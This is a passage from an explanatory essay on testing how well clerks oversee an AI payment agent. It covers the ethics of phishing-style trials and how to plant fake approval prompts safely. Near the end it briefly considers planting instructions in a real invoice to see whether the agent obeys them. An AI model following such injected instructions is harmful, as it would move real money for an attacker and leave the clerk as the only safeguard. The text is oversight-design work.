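In both phishing trials, staff were not asked for consent, and not all of them were told afterwards what had happened. They did know that their employer sometimes sent fake emails. UC San Diego Health also assured its staff that the results would not affect their employment, and the researchers in both trials worked with anonymised data. The university's ethics board classed the research as not involving human subjects because the data already existed and was anonymised. That reasoning applies to the researchers' analysis, but it doesn't settle whether an employer should trick its staff.

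Announcing the programme without saying when each fault will occur is fairer than relying on consent. Asking for consent before each fault would alert staff to the test, and consent to the whole programme means little if they can't easily refuse. Before the programme starts, the employer should tell staff and their representatives what kinds of faults to expect, how often, what it will record and who will see the records. Both groups should have a chance to object to the plan, and anyone who finds unannounced tests especially distressing should be able to take announced ones instead.

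The effect of testing on trust is uncertain. Ho and colleagues cite interviews in which employees liked phishing simulations and felt they had learned from them, but the interviewees had volunteered. Other studies they cite found stress, fatigue and less confidence among employees in their ability to cope. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can waste time and make staff distrust the company. An employer can limit these harms by avoiding faults that exploit worries about pay or job security, and by thanking people who catch a fault. In the Zurich trial, staff who were told they had correctly reported a malicious email later reported more.

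Results from unannounced tests shouldn't decide whether a clerk keeps their access, partly because the clerk had no chance to prepare or ask for an adjustment. If a clerk fails several of these tests, the employer can bring forward the next announced test and base any decision on that.

Safety is the strongest objection, because people may respond to a fake emergency as if it were real. The Zurich company cancelled one of its planned emails, a fake request from the chief executive, after it caused confusion. A clerk who spots a planted change of bank details might follow the training and end the session, have the agent's access revoked and warn the supplier. Forty real payments would then be late, and the supplier would be investigating an attack that hadn't happened. It would be worse if a clerk, after a few tests, saw a real attack, assumed it was another test and told nobody. Staff therefore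 need the same instruction for tests and real attacks, to stop the action and report it, and the security team has to treat every report as real until it has checked.

Announced tests should come first. Unannounced faults are worth adding once staff have been trained, the tool has passed the basic checks, and the employer can plant a fault without affecting real data or systems.

### Planting a fault without changing anything

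The planted request should be one that can't run, as in Anthropic's experiment. Adapting this test to a working payment system is a proposal, and it would need more safeguards than a laboratory test does.

Suppose the agent wants to update a supplier's postal address and has paused for permission. The software holds that request and shows the clerk a planted one instead: "Change the bank account for the printing supplier to the one ending 6058." The planted request isn't connected to any tool call, so choosing "approve" or "deny" only records the clerk's answer. The agent never receives the planted request or the answer, so it can't act on either. As soon as the clerk decides, the screen displays a notice that this was a test, along with the real request.

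The clerk may ask the agent why it is changing the account instead of clicking. The agent can't explain a change it didn't propose, so the software should intercept the question, record it as a check and reveal the test. The software can't intercept a phone call to the supplier, so the security team should know about each planted fault and be ready to end the test when the clerk calls. The prompt should also disappear if the clerk doesn't answer within a few minutes.

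A second barrier should protect the money if the first one fails. For example, the bank software could reject every account number on a list reserved for tests. If the test controller stops working, the system should discard the planted prompt. Before the first use, somebody should click every button, including "always allow", and confirm that no record or permission changes. The test also needs its own log, or an auditor may later investigate a bank change that never happened.

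Planting instructions in a real invoice to see whether the agent follows them is much more dangerous, because if it does, a hijacked system has access to real money and the clerk is the only remaining safeguard. Altering a real supplier's record is no safer, because a colleague might pay the wrong account during the test. Both scenarios should be tested in the simulator.

Unannounced tests are therefore suitable only for faults that a clerk can recognise from the prompt and the request, such as a bank change nobody asked for or a deletion during a payment run, and not for stale sources.

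### Where in the day to put it

The timing of tests should be unpredictable. If the fault always appears on the first Monday of the month, staff will learn to be careful that day. The software can introduce each fault on a random day, after a random number of prompts in the session. Some faults should come early in a session and some late, because people may catch fewer after a long run of approvals.

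To measure that decline, the employer should show the same fault early to a random half of the clerks and late to the other half. Otherwise, misses caused by a hard fault that happens to come late will look like fatigue. In a simulator session, the employer can do the same with several faults and vary the gaps between them, leaving at least one long stretch of ordinary work.

The software should skip a clerk who has just dealt with a real fault, because people in the programming experiment seemed more alert straight after a visible failure. It should also skip anyone handling a real security incident or about to miss the bank's deadline. A busy afternoon is a fair time for a test, but in the last ten minutes before the bank closes, a clerk who correctly stops to investigate could make real payments late. The simulator can reproduce that deadline pressure without delaying real payments.
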